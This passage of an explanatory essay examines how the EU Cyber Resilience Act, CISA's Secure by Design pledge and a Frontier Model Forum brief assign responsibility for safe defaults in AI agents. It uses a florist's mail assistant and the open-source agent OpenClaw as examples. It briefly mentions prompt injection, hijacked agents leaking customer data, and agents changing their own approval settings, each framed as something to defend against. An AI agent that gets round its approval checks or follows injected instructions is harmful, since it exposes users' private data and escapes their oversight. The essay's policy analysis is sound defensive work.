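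The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the main requirements apply to older products only if the maker substantially modifies them after the 2027 deadline. Agents change quickly, and a new feature that raises the security risk can count as a substantial modification. But the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) interprets the guidance to mean that such a change doesn't oblige the maker to bring the whole older product into compliance. An unsafe default from before the deadline might therefore remain if later updates don't change it.

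A maker that breaks the main requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €50 million. Authorities can also require the maker to withdraw or recall the product, and consumer groups can sue on behalf of the people harmed.

A separate European directive on defective products makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by their unsafe products, even if they were not at fault. According to the Act's preamble, failing to supply security updates can trigger this liability. Unlike a fine, which goes to the state, a liability claim can compensate the person who suffered the loss.

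### Which agents the Act covers

Coverage depends on how the agent reaches the user and whether someone makes money from it.

| How the florist gets her agent | Does the Act cover it? | Who must give her a safe default? |
|---|---|---|
| She buys a program and installs it | Yes | The maker |
| She uses it only through a website | Generally no | Nobody, under this Act |
| She uses it through the maker's phone app | Yes, including the maker's servers that the app needs | The maker |
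| She downloads a free open-source agent that nobody monetises | No | Nobody, under this Act |
| She buys a product built on an open-source agent | Yes, if it runs on her side | The company that sells it |

A commercial agent that people download is the simplest case. Giving the program away doesn't exempt the maker if it uses the program to earn money from other services. If the maker also runs the language model on its own servers, and the agent can't work without it, those servers count as part of the product. A model that another company developed and runs isn't part of the product, although the agent's maker would presumably still have to consider the risks of relying on it.

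The Act mostly does not cover hosted agents. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, quotes the Commission's guidance that running remotely and being "merely accessed by the user" does not by itself make software a product under the Act. The Act could therefore cover the florist's assistant when she installs the maker's app but not when she opens the same assistant in a browser, even if it has the same access to her mail. A different European law, the NIS2 directive, requires medium-sized and larger cloud companies to manage their security risks. But it regulates how the company protects its services, and has no equivalent rule that each product must arrive with safe settings.

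Whether the Act covers free open-source software depends mainly on whether anyone supplies it commercially. According to Orrick, a project that gives its software away is generally outside the Act, even if it offers optional paid support. Open Source For You lists practices that bring a project under the Act, including selling enterprise editions and asking for donations that people effectively have to make to get the software or essential updates. Requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility does too.

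OpenClaw is a free download without such conditions, so it would probably fall outside the main requirements. An organisation that supports it over the long term might count as an open-source steward, a category with lighter duties. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. They don't have to guarantee a safe default, and authorities can't fine them.

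A company that sells a program built on OpenClaw would be responsible for the whole product, including the parts that volunteers wrote. It would have to check those parts and report any flaws it found to the people who maintain them. But many users download OpenClaw directly from the project, so no seller has these duties for their copies. The add-ons they install may not be covered either, because a website doesn't become a distributor of software just by hosting it for download.

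### Voluntary promises and official advice

The United States has relied more on persuasion. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, began a Secure by Design programme in 2023, which produced that year's joint guidance for software makers. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed a pledge to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including reducing default passwords. The pledge covers much of what European law now requires, but companies face no fine for failing to act on it. A voluntary programme also depends more on the people who run it than a statute does, and the two officials who had led Secure by Design left CISA in April 2025, during wider staff cuts at the agency.

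Official advice about agents is aimed more at organisations that use them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns against overly broad permissions, which is sensible for a company with security staff, but the warning is unlikely to reach a florist who deploys an agent.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The document calls agent security a "shared responsibility". It asks developers to anticipate how people will use their models, assess the risks and keep working on defences against prompt injection. It suggests that deployers, meaning those who serve an agent to users, run it in a sandbox, apply least privilege, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to give it.

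The florist installs her own agent, so she has both the deployer's duties and the user's. The European law makes the maker responsible for some of the same work.

| Protection | Cyber Resilience Act | Frontier Model Forum's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Safe settings at the start | The maker supplies them | Not among the duties it lists for developers |
| Control over access | The maker builds it in | The deployer applies least privilege |
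| Limits on damage | The maker designs them in | The deployer uses a sandbox |
| Records of what happened | The maker builds in logging, which the user can turn off | The deployer keeps logs where appropriate |
| Choice of tasks and permissions | Largely left to the user, within the maker's design | The user decides |

The difference matters less in a large company, whose security team can do the deployer's share. There is also a reasonable case for dividing the work, because the deployer knows whether the model will be connected to a test folder or a hospital's records, and the developer may not. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that some users can judge the risks better than others, and that approval prompts can create an illusion of oversight when people click through them. For users, it mainly proposes help with understanding the risks and managing permissions, which requires skills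 the florist doesn't have.

The brief also describes a stricter option, which is to deny every agent at least one part of the "lethal trifecta" of private data, strangers' messages and outside contact. A maker could adopt this as a default. A mail assistant, for example, could read messages only from trusted senders. The florist's assistant would then miss messages from every new customer, so the brief is right that such limits make agents less useful.

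### The burden on small and volunteer projects

A two-person company must spend proportionally far more than Google to write a risk assessment, keep technical documentation and fix flaws for five years. In *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, Muncaster (2026) reports the Open Source Security Foundation's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the law and unaware of its deadline. If compliance looks expensive or uncertain, some developers may stop publishing useful software or keep it out of Europe.

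The law's drafters addressed part of this complaint. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, writes that the original 2022 proposal alarmed free-software developers, but that the final text and the July guidance exempt individual contributors and projects that earn no money. Very small companies are also exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. It remains unclear whether organisations that give projects only occasional help have the steward's duties. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law complains that the Commission didn't clearly exempt them.

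Developers can also release unfinished software for testing if they label it clearly and offer it only for as long as the test requires. This allows an experiment like the early OpenClaw, but a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its commercial agent a beta forever.

The exemptions protect volunteers but leave the florist at risk, because a hijacked agent can leak her customers' addresses whether or not she paid for it. Still, making unpaid programmers legally responsible for every copy of their software would be harsh, and would probably cause more free software to be withdrawn than made safe. It may be better to place new duties on companies that profit from these projects, for instance by selling servers with an agent already installed. The current Act applies to those companies only if what they sell counts as a product rather than a remote service.

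### Compliance on paper

For most products, the maker does its own assessment and signs a declaration that the product complies. The Act requires stricter checks for some categories, including password managers, web browsers and general-purpose smart home assistants. A personal agent that mainly handles mail and files probably falls outside those categories, so its maker could approve the default settings itself. A company could write a long risk assessment and still ship an agent that the florist can't use safely.

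Authorities can demand the assessment, test the product and impose fines, so a false declaration carries some risk. Some defaults are also easy to verify. An inspector can install an agent, accept every suggested setting and check whether a stranger can connect to it. That test wouldn't show what happens after the owner tries to reach the agent from her phone. Inspectors would learn more by asking several novices to complete that task and then examining their settings.

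### What counts as a safe default for an agent?

The Act defines 51 terms but not "secure by default". OpenClaw's makers deliberately let the agent run commands without asking, Anthropic sends most commands to an automated reviewer, and a cautious competitor might require approval for each one. All three could claim their default is secure. The British password rule leaves much less room for disagreement.

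Technical standards are supposed to make the general requirements concrete, and a maker that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. Fermigier reported in mid-September 2026 that the EU had not yet recognised any for this law. According to *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission proposed in July to give the standards bodies two more months for their drafts. One of the general parts isn't due until autumn 2027, shortly before the main requirements take effect. The product-specific drafts the guide describes cover equipment such as firewalls and routers, so agent makers may have to work from general principles for some time.

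Broad wording is useful because a law can outlast the technology that prompted it. A narrow rule written after the Mirai botnet would have covered passwords but not prompt injection. The drafters chose requirements that don't depend on a particular technology and left the details to documents that are easier to revise.

A standard for agents could already settle some of those details. It could require authentication for incoming network connections and a sandbox for code from strangers, and it could bar the agent from changing its own approval settings. Inspectors could test all three requirements without knowing anything about the owner, but they would need to know about the florist to test a rule on how much of her mail her assistant may read.
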